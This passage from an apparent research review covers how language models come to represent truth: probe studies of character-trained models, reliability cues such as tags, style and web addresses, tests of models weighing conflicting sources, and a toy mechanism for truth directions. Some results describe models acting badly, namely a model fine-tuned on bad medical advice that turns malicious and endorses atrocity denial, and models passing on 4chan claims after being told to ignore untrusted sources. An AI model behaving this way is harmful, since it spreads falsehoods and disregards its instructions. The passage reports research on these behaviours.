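| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After the lightest training, the model spoke fluently as the character, but what it represented as true barely changed. When challenged about the aether, the model playing Darwin stayed in character but withdrew the claim, explaining that he was no physicist. When challenged on the character's beliefs that are still true, it stood by them 65% of the time, so it wasn't giving way to every objection. The deeper character training changed more, making the model deny modern truths unknown to the character 37.5 percentage points more often than before, although the effect on the probes was less clear in a smaller model.

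Even in light role-play, the truth probes consistently scored falsehoods the character would have accepted higher than similar ones he would have rejected. But a separate probe for what the character would accept had a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction, so the truth probes were not just detecting what he would say. As in the arithmetic network, the model seems to keep the true answer available while it gives another author's answer.

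These results count against a simple version of the persona hypothesis, in which a model's representation of truth is only its inference about the author. They are weaker evidence against Joshi and colleagues' claim, which is about how the ability to tell truth from falsehood arises in pre-training. A model could learn this ability by grouping authors and still, once trained, represent truth separately from any one of them. Darwin is also a poor example of an untruthful author. He wrote carefully and his errors were those of his time, so a model might group him with reliable sources. Sturgeon and colleagues also caution that their probes may respond to how plausible or coherent a statement is. After the lightest training, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on average, but training had shifted the score by only 0.05, so the probes must have scored these beliefs well above ordinary falsehoods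 before training.

The model trained on bad medical advice is closer to an example of an untruthful persona, and its truth representation did shift. The figure of 0.28 is not directly comparable with the others because it comes from different statements, which denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible for them. These falsehoods shifted most, while the shift on neutral subjects, including ordinary factual errors, was close to zero. The persona therefore seems more malicious than unreliable, since an unreliable one should have made everyday factual errors shift towards true as well.

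## 2023–2026: cues and labels that mark reliable text

Joshi and colleagues left open which features truthful authors share, and several later studies tested candidates. Some candidates are indirect cues that tend to accompany accurate text, such as a formal style, correct spelling or a newspaper's name. Others are explicit signals that someone attaches to a text, such as a fact-checker's verdict, a web address or a quality score.

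A cue can affect a model in two ways. While the cue is in the context, it changes what the model predicts next, as in the earlier example of edited publications and a careless forum. During training, it can also change how much the model learns from each document, so that the model later repeats claims from reliable text more readily, even without the cue. A plain question to a chatbot comes with neither a web address nor a forum's spelling mistakes, so unless the question itself leads the model to imitate a careful author, a cue can explain the answer only in the second way.

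### Random tags that predict reliability

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2024; first released in 2023) tested for this effect on learning, using cues that meant nothing to the model beforehand. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people, with six questions for each, and replaced every name with a random alias. If Cleopatra's alias was "xyz", for example, a question might ask what xyz did, and the answer would be "queen". They also wrote definitions, each made up of a tag of six random characters, an alias and a name, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra". The experiment used Pythia-2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and had three steps.

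1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions and question–answer pairs, as separate documents. Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, so if the definition named Cleopatra, the answers about that alias were true of Cleopatra. Definitions with the other tag never matched. If one of these named Socrates, the answers about that alias were false of Socrates.
2. They then fine-tuned the model on definitions of new aliases, about 320 with each tag, and no questions about them.
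3. They asked the model questions about the new aliases. Whichever tag the definition had, they counted an answer as correct if it fitted the person named there.

The model answered more questions correctly when the definition had the reliable tag. The difference was small, but it held up over 20 runs, each with new tags and aliases. The training loss on the two kinds of definition was almost identical, so the model had learned to reproduce both about equally well, but it made more use of the ones tagged reliable when answering questions.

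Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and it is implicit here because nothing in the training procedure required it. The second round of training contained no questions, so favouring one tag could not lower the model's loss there. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes the result as an inference from the training data about which source is reliable, and notes that Berglund and colleagues found a similar effect in 2023.

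The effect became noticeable at 1 billion parameters and grew with model size. The researchers had expected this, because a model has to know that Socrates did not live in the UK before it can notice that a definition is wrong. They also found the effect in other language models, including LLaMA-2-7B. It appeared weakly in a small network trained from scratch on an artificial task about lists of numbers, so it does not depend on learning from ordinary text.

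Another version of the experiment varied how often the reliable tag was right. When it was right only half the time, the model ignored the tags and went by whether each definition matched the answers. When it was right 95% of the time, the tag mattered more than the match. The model absorbed wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than correct definitions with the unreliable tag, even though it had trained on answers that contradicted the wrong ones. If the same thing happens in pre-training, models will also learn the mistakes of a source that is usually right.

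### A new tag that beat the reliable one

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also asked the model directly for the name behind an alias, and the gap between the two tags was wider on this test. However, definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen before did better than definitions with the reliable tag, which the researchers could not explain. When they combined the two rounds of training into one, definitions with the reliable tag did better again. The two-stage result is therefore stronger evidence that the model discounted a bad source than that it gave extra weight to a good one.

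They considered two mechanisms. The first concerns gradients, the directions in which training examples push the model's parameters. If a definition and the questions about the same alias push in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answers. Training on small batches tends to favour parameters for which different examples push the same way. Aligning definitions with their questions does little harm to the loss when the two match, but would make the answers worse when they don't. The model could therefore reach a state where learning any new definition with the reliable tag improves its answers.

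The researchers found that, for definitions the model had not yet trained on, these directions were closer to those of the matching questions when the definition had the reliable tag. Larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost vanished when each step used the entire data set. This fits the explanation, but larger batches also made the model worse at the whole task, so the test is inconclusive.

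The second possible mechanism is selective retrieval, in which the model stores definitions with different tags slightly differently and learns to look up only the useful ones when it answers. If so, its activations on a question might reveal which tag the definition had. Linear probes could not recover the tag in the standard set-up, although they could when the alias came before the tag. The researchers therefore doubt that the model checks a source's reliability when it answers. The probe results suggest that the cue acts earlier, when the model learns the definition, but a failed linear probe is only moderate evidence that information is missing.

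The model may also learn to read the two tags as "this is true" and "this is false", although verdicts in plain words did not work reliably in a side experiment. The researchers replaced the tags with "is" and "isn't" and skipped the first round of training. The model did better on the "is" statements than on the "isn't" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about details such as the country where the person lived. Later experiments with warnings attached to false documents test explicit verdicts more thoroughly.

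All of these results come from artificial data, where the same tag recurred in hundreds of short documents. Krasheninnikov and colleagues had not reproduced them with the data that real models train on. They also warn that a source repeating conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could look reliable because so much other text agrees with it.

### Formal style and correct spelling

Ordinary pre-training text has no such tags, but its style varies. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tested whether style affects which of two conflicting claims a model learns. They invented 1,000 people and made up two conflicting versions of each person's birth date, birthplace, university, major and employer. For example, one version was written like a newspaper article and the other like a novel ("Once upon a time, specifically on October 22, 1803..."). Each version appeared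 in five differently worded biographies, so neither was more common.

The researchers fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on these biographies, then compared the probabilities it gave to short, plain statements of the two versions. The preference score is the percentage of cases in which the model gave the first version the higher probability, so 50 means no preference.

| Comparison | All facts | Birth dates | Majors |
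|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers over novels | 63.9 | 80.1 | 63.7 |
| Newspapers over social media | 60.7 | 77.6 | 53.7 |
| Scientific reports over novels | 61.8 | 75.5 | 62.6 |
| Scientific reports over social media | 59.1 | 76.0 | 55.8 |
| Good spelling over poor spelling | 59.5 | 74.5 | 48.1 |
| Newspapers over scientific reports | 50.3 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Social media over novels | 50.2 | 52.9 | 54.7 |

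The model preferred the formal styles to the informal ones and showed almost no preference within either group. It also learned faster from newspapers and scientific reports when the researchers trained it on one style at a time, with no conflicts. The preference for newspapers over social media grew with size across the Pythia models and reached 77.3 at 6.9 billion parameters. Two Chinese models tested on Chinese text scored 57.2 and 60.1.

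These effects are modest. The novel's version still won in more than a third of cases, and birth dates account for much of the average. Without them, the preference for newspapers over novels drops to about 60 and the preference for good spelling to about 56.

To test whether the model preferred newspapers only because the test statements read more like newspapers than like novels, Li and colleagues rewrote the statements in the style of a novel. The average hardly changed, at 64.8, but the scores for individual facts moved a great deal. The score for birth dates fell from 80.1 to 57.0, while that for majors rose from 63.7 to 83.5. The general preference seems robust, but its measured size for any one kind of fact depends strongly on the wording of the test.

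### Agreement with the rest of the data

A preference for newspapers would help a model answer truthfully, because newspapers are usually more accurate than novels. Li and colleagues propose that this preference comes from consistency rather than accuracy itself. Under their consistency-driven feature preference hypothesis, newspapers tend to agree with other text, and a model that picks up on this learns more from anything that reads like a newspaper.

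To test it, the researchers began each biography with "According to" and the name of a made-up source, such as a newspaper. The sources came from two groups, A and B, which always disagreed. For some people, the researchers added further biographies that named no source and supported A's version or B's in a chosen ratio, such as nine to one. For the rest, the model saw only one biography from each group, and the researchers measured whether it preferred A's version or B's.

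When the additional biographies supported A and B equally, the preference score was close to 50. As support shifted toward A, the model increasingly preferred A's version of facts that no other text confirmed. The same happened when the sources were issues of a single newspaper, with volume numbers below 1,000 for one group and above 1,000 for the other. There, the model had to learn a numerical rule because no fixed word identified each group. The preference developed over repeated passes through the data, levelling off around the tenth when support was nine to one.

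Li and colleagues then used the same method on the model's pre-trained preference for newspapers over novels. Additional biographies that supported the two styles equally removed the preference. When nine out of ten of these biographies supported the novels, the model came to prefer them. So a fairly small amount of fine-tuning can override what the model had learned about style, and the preference does not depend on truth itself.

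According to the hypothesis, a model can judge a source by how often it agrees with the majority, then use that judgment on questions where there is no majority. Suppose two sources disagree about a fact that appears nowhere else. Counting documents gives each version a probability of 50%. If one source has agreed with the rest of the text in nine out of ten earlier disputes, a model that takes this record into account can give that source's version a probability of 90%.

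In principle, this could even help against popular myths. An encyclopaedia and a rumour site can both be checked against other text on thousands of ordinary facts, such as dates and place names. The encyclopaedia will usually agree with the other text, so a model might also favour it on the few topics where most people are wrong. Li and colleagues did not test this, since each disputed fact in their test set had one biography on each side. The same mechanism would favour the myth on a topic where the myth dominates and few other facts are available for comparison.

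It is hard to check whether pre-training produced the preferences in this way. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) points out that a released model's training data are fixed and that cues in natural documents rarely conflict. A formal article tends to be well spelled, name its sources and match other articles, so a preference for it could come from any of these features. Li and colleagues could separate them only in fine-tuning, because repeating pre-training under controlled conditions would have cost too much.

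### Labelling the useful part of the data

Developers could also give a model the cue directly. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested this with invented biographies. One eighth of the training text described people who each appeared 100 times. The rest was junk, drawn from biographies of 100 million people, most of whom appeared once or not at all. The researchers measured how much information about the recurring people the model stored per parameter.

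Adding junk to the training data could cut the knowledge the model stored from useful biographies to a twentieth of what it stored without junk. When each useful biography appeared three times as often, for 300 appearances in total, the model still stored only a third as much as without junk. Allen-Zhu and Li then put one special token at the start of every useful biography, without telling the model what it meant. With the token, the model stored half as much as without junk at the original number of appearances, and just as much at 300. They compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia article and conclude that models can learn on their own which sites are rich in knowledge.

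The junk biographies in the experiment differed from the useful ones only in how rarely each person appeared. They were not false and did not contradict the useful ones. The token helped the model use its limited capacity for facts that would come up again. A rumour repeated thousands of times would therefore count as useful data by Allen-Zhu and Li's definition. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' tags, by contrast, predicted whether a definition agreed with other text.

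### Training with web addresses

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tried the idea on real web text. They note that documents about Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, range from biographies to jokes, and that models normally train on them without labels. For the first 90% of training, they put the site's domain name, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document, but did not train the model to predict it. For the last 10%, they left the name out so that the model would also work without it.

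A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7% on ten tests, compared with 55.7% for ordinary training. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The tests included TruthfulQA, on which this method can be compared with two other ways of improving a model.

| Training | TruthfulQA | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.2% | 55.7% |
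| Text selected for quality | 37.8% | 56.0% |
| 50% more text | 37.8% | 56.7% |
| Domain names added | 38.5% | 56.7% |

The domain names raised the TruthfulQA score by 3.3 points. But TruthfulQA is a small test, and the researchers trained each model once. If we treat the two scores as independent samples, the margin of error on the difference is about 4.6 points, so the gain could be due to chance. It is also barely larger than the gain from training on more text.

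Gao and colleagues then replaced each domain name with a random string, using the same string for every document from a site. The average stayed at 56.7%. The strings showed which documents came from the same site but carried no information about reputation, such as Wikipedia's. Random tags had likewise been enough for Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model. But labels for a document's topic worked about as well, at 56.6%. Topic is a poor guide to reliability, so the improvement may come from sorting the text into groups of any kind. The researchers suggest that the model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or that it may build a more orderly representation of the text without distinguishing good text from bad.

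Adding a domain name to the question had a clearer effect. With no worked examples in the prompt, the model got 54.7% of questions right on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge. This rose to 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, factmonster.com, and fell to 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The model's parameters were the same each time, so the address must have changed how well it used what it had already learned. This fits the idea that a model answers like the source it takes the text to come from. However, the questions were not about myths, and a trivia site also resembles a test in its format.

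Other groups have had mixed results. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. A model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match ordinary training, but this benefit appeared only when the prompt contained five worked examples. Without examples, it averaged 46.9%, against 46.7% for ordinary training. The researchers also could not reproduce Gao and colleagues' gain with that group's method, which removes the addresses at the end of training.

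*When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) suggests why short prompts benefit less. In experiments on artificial languages, models trained with labels became worse at inferring a text's hidden type from a few words, and caught up only when the prompt was longer. When a label gives the source, training puts less pressure on the model to recognise it from the text. This is a drawback for truthfulness in particular, because a plain question is short and has no label.

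### Scoring and selecting text by quality

A quality score seems closer to a label for truth than a web address does. Fan and colleagues tried scores from 3 to 5 and found no benefit. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) later used the same scores in steps ten times finer, which sped up training about as much as web addresses did. Combining the scores with addresses gave no further gain in the end. They conclude that a label has to be detailed to be useful.

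The scores came from a classifier trained to predict another model's ratings of how educational pages are, but a clear, well-organised page can still be wrong. All the text had already passed a quality filter, so the experiment could not test what happens when a label separates careful text from misinformation. The nine tests measured general knowledge and language skills, and none was about misconceptions.

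Developers more often use such scores to decide which text to include at all. In Gao and colleagues' comparison, selecting the top 70% of documents raised the score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, by 2.6 points. This gain is again within the margin of error, and their text had already been through one round of the same selection. The type of text also matters for ordinary facts. *Probing Across Time* (2021) trained an earlier model, RoBERTa, separately on Wikipedia, news and stories. Of all the kinds of knowledge tested, factual knowledge depended most on the choice of text, and the model learned facts very slowly from stories.

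Filtering training data can make a model more truthful even if the model cannot recognise reliable text. If a filter removes more pages that repeat a myth than pages that correct it, the correct answer becomes more common in the remaining text, and a model that matches frequencies will give it more often. The judgement about sources then comes from the filter or its designer.

### Judging a source in the prompt

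Researchers have also tested whether finished models weigh sources sensibly when a prompt contains conflicting documents. This matters for assistants that search the web, but it is a different ability from discounting a source during training. A model can directly compare claims and their sources within a prompt, whereas conflicting training documents may be billions of tokens apart, and a cue in them can have a lasting effect only by changing the model's parameters. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put the definitions into the prompt instead of the training data, the model used them, but implicit meta-learning did not occur.

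Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models pairs of tables about invented people, places and organisations. The two tables in each pair differed in one detail, and the model had to choose between the two versions. The researchers used tables so that writing style would not affect the choice. They recorded the model's probabilities first with no sources named, then with each table attributed to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user. The shift in probability measured the effect of the source.

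Overall, the models ranked government sources highest, followed by newspapers, and then private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either kind of individual. The models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media users with more followers. Most models still usually picked one of the two versions when they could reply that the question was unanswerable, although nothing in the prompt established which version was correct.

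Repetition overrode this ranking. When Schuster and colleagues showed models a social media user's table twice and the government's table once, every model switched to the social media version. The second copy came from the same user and added no evidence, but it shifted the preference by an average of 30 percentage points. Two tables from different users shifted it by 34 points. When the researchers instead named both users above a single table, the shift was only 6 points and the models still preferred the government's table. The models responded much more to repeated text than to the number of sources that agreed.

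Telling the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Fine-tuning worked better. Training Gemma-3-4B to give the same probabilities whether or not a table was repeated, and also prompting it to consider credibility, reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preference. This also worked for types of source not included in the training. None of the models could reason step by step before choosing, and the two versions were always equally plausible, unlike a fact and a conspiracy theory.

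### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

*The SMeL Test* (Synthetic Media Literacy; Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025) gave models full documents and let them reason. GPT-4o wrote the documents, which described invented agencies, crimes and disasters in the styles of sources ranging from the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* to 4chan and fan fiction. Each document was labelled with a web address, and in every task the prompt told the model to disregard untrustworthy sources. The table shows how often models used information from the 4chan document or otherwise failed to give the right answer.

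| Model | Only 4chan has an answer | *Britannica* and 4chan conflict | Summary from both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 18.3% | 45.7% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 10.3% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.3% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| o4-mini | 95.8% | 1.3% | 23.7% |
| o3 | 99.2% | 1.3% | 40.7% |

The last three models, which reason before they answer, did very well when a good source contradicted the bad one. But when only the bad source had an answer, most models repeated it almost every time instead of replying "I don't know". All of the models could identify the better sources when asked separately. Gemini, for instance, identified fan fiction as a non-factual source in its reasoning, but then included a grant programme from it in its summary. Errors were also more common with real news articles, where the reliable and unreliable documents looked more alike. Gemini's error rate was 24% on these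 articles, compared with an average of 9% on the invented documents.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, but tests from 2026 still find large differences between models. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) added a wrong answer to multiple-choice questions and described its source as correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma followed the wrong answer in 1.3%, 8.8% and 58.6% of cases, and Claude in 2.6%, 2.1% and 20.3%. GPT-5.4 followed it in 7% to 10% of cases, whatever the description. It is not obvious which behaviour is best. A source that is right 90% of the time deserves some weight, but ignoring it is reasonable when the model already assigns a high probability to its own answer.

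Attempts to improve this judgement have had limited success. In a preliminary experiment in *ConflictScore* (2026), asking a model to rate the trustworthiness of retrieved documents before revising its answers raised its TruthfulQA score only from 85.03 to 85.19. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two small models to give the same answer with or without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. For this reason, *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends testing each question with both genuine corrections and plausible false ones, to distinguish a model that weighs sources from one that has just become harder or easier to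 persuade.

Ahdritz and Kleiman suspect that the weakness begins in pre-training. A model usually gets documents with no record of their origin, so it has to tell sources apart mainly by superficial features of style. It also rarely sees two documents on the same subject side by side, which makes contradictions hard to detect. They suggest that models trained with web addresses might do better on their test, but the existing models of this kind were too small and lacked modern post-training.

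## 2025: how a truth direction can form when true statements appear together

A newspaper's name or careful spelling can mark a text as reliable, but many passages have no such cue. In October 2025, Ravfogel and colleagues showed that a network can learn to separate true from false without one, because the truth of one claim in a passage can help predict the truth of the next. If one claim is false, the next may be more likely to be false too. A model that has memorised some facts can compare a passage's claims with them and adjust its next prediction.

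This depends on the "truth co-occurrence hypothesis", the idea that in ordinary text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most people to add that the Earth is flat. Groups of truthful and untruthful writers, as in the persona hypothesis, would produce this pattern, but the co-occurrence hypothesis doesn't require the writers in a group to share a style. It is meant to explain why training produces the truth directions that earlier studies had found with probes.

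### Two claims and a hidden bit

To remove every other cue, the researchers invented a language in which each text has four tokens:

x y x′ y′

The first token, x, is a subject such as "the capital of France", and the second, y, is an attribute such as "Paris". The third, x′, is another subject, such as "Churchill's nationality", and the fourth, y′, is another attribute, such as "British". Each subject x has one correct attribute, written g(x).

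A hidden bit, T, determines whether a text is true or false. With probability ρ the text is true, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise the text is false, and a program picks both attributes at random from the full list. The text doesn't include T, and true and false texts use the same words. When a network predicts y′, its only evidence about T is whether y matches g(x), which it can detect only if it has memorised g(x).

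### What the hidden bit is worth

Suppose a network has memorised every fact and there are n possible attributes. If it ignores the first claim, its best prediction gives the correct second attribute a probability of about ρ and spreads the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. If it infers T, it can assign probability 1 to the correct attribute in true texts and 1/n to every attribute in false ones. The table shows the loss on y′ in each case, in bits.

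| | True text | False text |
|---|---|---|
| Network ignores T | log(1/ρ) | log n + log(1/(1 − ρ)) |
| Network infers T | 0 | log n |
| Saving | log(1/ρ) | log(1/(1 − ρ)) |

A share ρ of the texts are true, so the average saving is:

H₂(ρ) = ρ log(1/ρ) + (1 − ρ) log(1/(1 − ρ))

This quantity is the binary entropy of ρ, which measures how uncertain T is before the network reads anything. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very long list of attributes, because a random attribute is occasionally the correct one. The saving is 1 bit when half of the texts are true, about 0.72 bits when 80% are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are true. With 512 attributes and 99% true texts, inferring T still cuts the average loss on the second attribute by almost half, from about 0.17 bits to 0.09.

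The network predicts the next token better if it learns when to rely less on what it has memorized. After a false first claim, it can't predict which wrong attribute will follow, because the program picks one at random, but it can assign a lower probability to the correct attribute.

### Comparing a claim with a stored fact

Ravfogel and colleagues first studied a network small enough to take apart. It has one attention layer, which averages information from all the tokens so far, followed by a normalisation step, which divides the resulting vector by its length. Each token has its own fixed direction, and training adjusts only a matrix W, which controls what each token contributes to the average. With 20 subjects, 20 attributes and 80% true texts, training produced approximately this structure:

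W e(x) = −α₁ e(x) + β₁ u(g(x))

W e(y) = α₂ e(g⁻¹(y)) − β₂ u(y)

Here e(x) is the direction for x as an input, u(y) is the direction that makes y more probable as an output, and g⁻¹(y) is the subject whose correct attribute is y. All four coefficients are positive, so a subject adds its stored attribute, an attribute adds its matching subject, and each subtracts itself.

If all four coefficients are 1, "France" contributes −France + Paris and "Paris" contributes France − Paris, so the sum is zero. "Rome" contributes Italy − Rome, so "France" followed by "Rome" gives −France + Paris + Italy − Rome, in which nothing cancels. In general, the squared length of the sum is smaller by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂ for a matching pair than for a mismatched one.

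The normalisation step turns this difference in length into a difference in confidence. When the network reaches the second subject, the network's vector also contains that subject's stored attribute. Dividing the vector by a smaller length gives this attribute a higher score, and so a higher probability.

For example, suppose all four coefficients are 3, and ignore what W adds for each token's position. Before normalisation, the correct second attribute has a score of 1 whether or not the first claim was true. Normalisation divides this score by the length of the whole vector, which is 1.41 after a true claim and 2.45 after a false one, so the score becomes 0.71 or 0.41 respectively. With 20 subjects and 20 attributes, the network then gives the correct attribute a probability of about 94% after a true claim and 35% after a false one.

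The circuit is imperfect. After a false claim, the best prediction would give each of the 20 attributes a probability of 5%, but the correct attribute of the first subject also gets 35%, because the network retrieves it for the comparison and doesn't cancel it afterward. Ravfogel and colleagues prove that these two scores are always tied after a false claim.

Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect truth in this network. Before normalisation, the vectors for false texts lie in many directions around those for true texts, and the researchers prove that no flat boundary can separate the two groups. Every vector contains the same component for its position in the text. True texts have shorter vectors, so dividing by length leaves them with more of this component, and a probe can classify a text by that component alone.

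### Does the network need false texts?

In this small network, a truth direction forms even when every training text is true (ρ = 1). The researchers show mathematically that three large training steps produce almost the whole structure, two on predicting the first attribute and one on predicting the second. This result holds at ρ = 1, even though inferring T doesn't improve prediction there. Here the truth direction is a by-product of training a network with normalisation, not of false statements appearing together.

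Falsehoods do matter once the network can also learn which tokens to attend to. If all the texts are true, the first claim gives no useful information about the second, so the network learns not to attend to it and no truth direction forms. When just 0.1% of the texts are false, a truth direction does form, although it takes longer. This fits the hypothesis, because false texts make the first claim informative about the second. Ravfogel and colleagues show why training on true texts alone moves attention away from the first claim, but they don't yet have a theory of how a few false texts prevent this.

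### Memorisation first, truth later

In the main experiment, the researchers trained every part of a one-layer network on 512 subjects and 512 attributes. Training ran for 50,000 batches of 128 texts, and 99% of the training texts were true. During training, the researchers repeatedly fitted linear probes to the network's activations and tested the probes on equal numbers of true and false texts.

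The network learned in two phases:

1. **Memorisation.** Within about 1,000 batches, it had learned the facts and predicted more than 99% of the attributes in true texts correctly. It was just as confident in the correct second attribute when the first claim was false, which made its loss on false texts high.
2. **Truth encoding.** After about 7,500 batches, or roughly 1 million texts, the probes quite suddenly began to separate true texts from false ones. At about the same time, the network became less confident in the correct second attribute after a false claim.

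This order makes sense because a network can't compare a claim with a fact it hasn't stored. Memorising a fact also reduces the loss by almost 9 bits each time the network predicts the fact's attribute, while tracking truth reduces it by only 0.08 bits. Only about 1% of the first million texts, or roughly 10,000, were false, so the network had few false examples to learn from.

The pattern persisted when the researchers changed the number of layers, the number of facts and the share of true texts. The narrowest networks, with vectors of 32 numbers, did not develop the encoding. In four out of five runs with three layers, the network evaluated the first claim at its attribute, then copied the result to the second subject, where it was needed. One-layer networks had to do the comparison at the second subject.

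Ravfogel and colleagues then moved from invented tokens to English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts such as where someone was born or which language they speak. They made false versions by substituting another attribute of the same kind, and paired true sentences with true ones and false with false. They then trained small transformers that also had the feed-forward layers of ordinary language models. These networks also memorised first and separated true from false later. By the end of training, a probe on the last layer could tell the two apart almost perfectly.

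This experiment shows that the mechanism doesn't require artificial tokens, but it can't measure how often falsehoods appear together in real text, because the researchers paired the statements themselves. They also trained each network on just one kind of fact, so the experiment can't explain a direction shared across topics, as when Marks and Tegmark's probes transferred from number comparisons to Spanish vocabulary.

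### The phases in a larger model

The researchers used checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B as a model trained on ordinary web text. They had it complete CounterFact statements that followed either true or false statements, and recorded how often it did so correctly. They also measured how much more uncertain its prediction was after false statements, and how well a probe could tell whether the preceding statements were true.

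| Training step | Correct completions | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe score (0.5 is chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| 3,000 | 24% | 0.219 | 0.59 |
| 10,000 | 55% | 0.286 | 0.67 |
| 40,000 | 73% | 0.329 | 0.76 |
| 80,000 | 82% | 0.419 | 0.80 |
| 143,000 | 88% | 0.518 | 0.83 |

All three measures rose together for most of training, so memorisation and truth encoding did not happen in clearly separate phases. But the uncertainty gap kept widening after memorisation had slowed. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that the phases overlap because a real model keeps encountering new facts, so it is still memorising some when it can already check others.

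The results support the order of events more than the proposed mechanism. In Pythia, the separation between true and false built up gradually over many layers, and the researchers found no evidence that normalisation creates it. They present the small network as an example of one way a truth direction can form, and expect larger models to use additional or different mechanisms.

Training can also be less orderly than in Pythia. Wen and colleagues found that the OLMo3 models they tested kept switching between judging claims by truth and by plausibility throughout pre-training. Across all their tests, a checkpoint that followed the general rule on one dataset often didn't follow it on another, which is hard to reconcile with a single ability that switches on once.

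### False sentences before a question

If a model tracks whether a passage is reliable, false statements should make it less likely to answer an unrelated question correctly. Ravfogel and colleagues tested this by having Llama-3-8B complete CounterFact sentences about the languages people speak after reading either true or false sentences of the same type. The correct answer was 4.55 times less likely after two false sentences than after two true ones, averaged on a logarithmic scale over 128 sets of sentences.

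They then tested whether the truth direction contributes to this effect. A linear probe could separate true sentences from false ones with more than 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. At layer 11, they took the average activation for true sentences, subtracted the average for false ones, and added three times the difference to the model's activations. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language, even after false sentences. A direction that only distinguishes probable from improbable text might have had some of the same effect, as one did in Marks and Tegmark's steering experiment.

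Copying is another possible explanation for the drop. Liu and Chu (2026) tested 26 models in *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* and found that a sentence in the prompt becomes more likely to appear in the answer, even if it is false. For example, if the prompt contains "Tokyo is part of France", a model is more likely to write that sentence when asked which country Tokyo is in. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports a similar pattern in seven models on difficult science questions, where more than 75% of the wrong choices repeated an error already in the conversation.

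Copying alone doesn't easily explain the result with Llama. The true sentences also named languages that would usually have been wrong for the person in the question, so copying them should have lowered the probability of the correct answer too. Copying could still explain part of the difference if the correct language happened to appear more often in the true sentences than in the false ones.

Long tasks provide evidence closer to the hypothesis. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more mistakes at later steps when the record of earlier steps contains more mistakes. Larger models had the same problem. But when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, the effect disappeared, even if every earlier answer in the record was wrong. So even a strong tendency to continue in the same way can be changed.

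Context can reverse what a truth direction indicates. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), an "opposite day" prompt lowered Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on general factual questions from 99% to 12%. After a conversation about consciousness, factual and non-factual answers to questions on that subject swapped sides along a direction that normally separates them. A direction that only compared each claim with a stored fact would not change this way.

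The 4.55 figure comes from one model and one kind of fact, and a prompt's wording can have a very large effect. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, gave 31 models a false statement such as "The capital of Poland is London" and then asked about that capital. In a question-and-answer format, Qwen3-14B never favoured the capital it had memorised. When it had to complete a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of", it favoured the memorised capital 95% of the time. Unlike the false statements in the Llama test, these directly contradicted the answer, but the result still shows that generalising from a single format is risky.

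### Do false claims cluster in real text?

The hypothesis also makes a claim about ordinary writing, which Ravfogel and colleagues tested on MAVEN-Fact, a dataset of articles in which annotators labelled whether each mentioned event happened. The researchers kept the 71,274 mentions, from 2,913 articles, whose labels they classed as certain. About 2.1% of these were labelled "certain-false". If the false mentions were scattered at random, two mentions from the same article would both be false 0.044% of the time. The actual figure was 0.09%, about twice as high, and the difference is far too large to be chance.

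However, the annotators for *MAVEN-Fact* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) judged each event only from the text, so their labels don't measure whether a claim is false. "Certain-false" means that, according to the text, the event definitely did not happen. In the sentence "The storm did not reach the coast", the storm's arrival would be certain-false even if the sentence is true. If an article invented a battle and described it as real, the battle would be certain-true.

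The choice of articles makes the dataset even less suitable. Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news, but they are the opening sections of English Wikipedia articles (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *MAVEN*). About a third are about military conflicts, and many others are about hurricanes, attacks and concert tours. Some of these topics involve several events that didn't happen, such as cancelled concerts or failed attacks. The result therefore shows that such events appear together in encyclopaedia articles, but not that false claims do.

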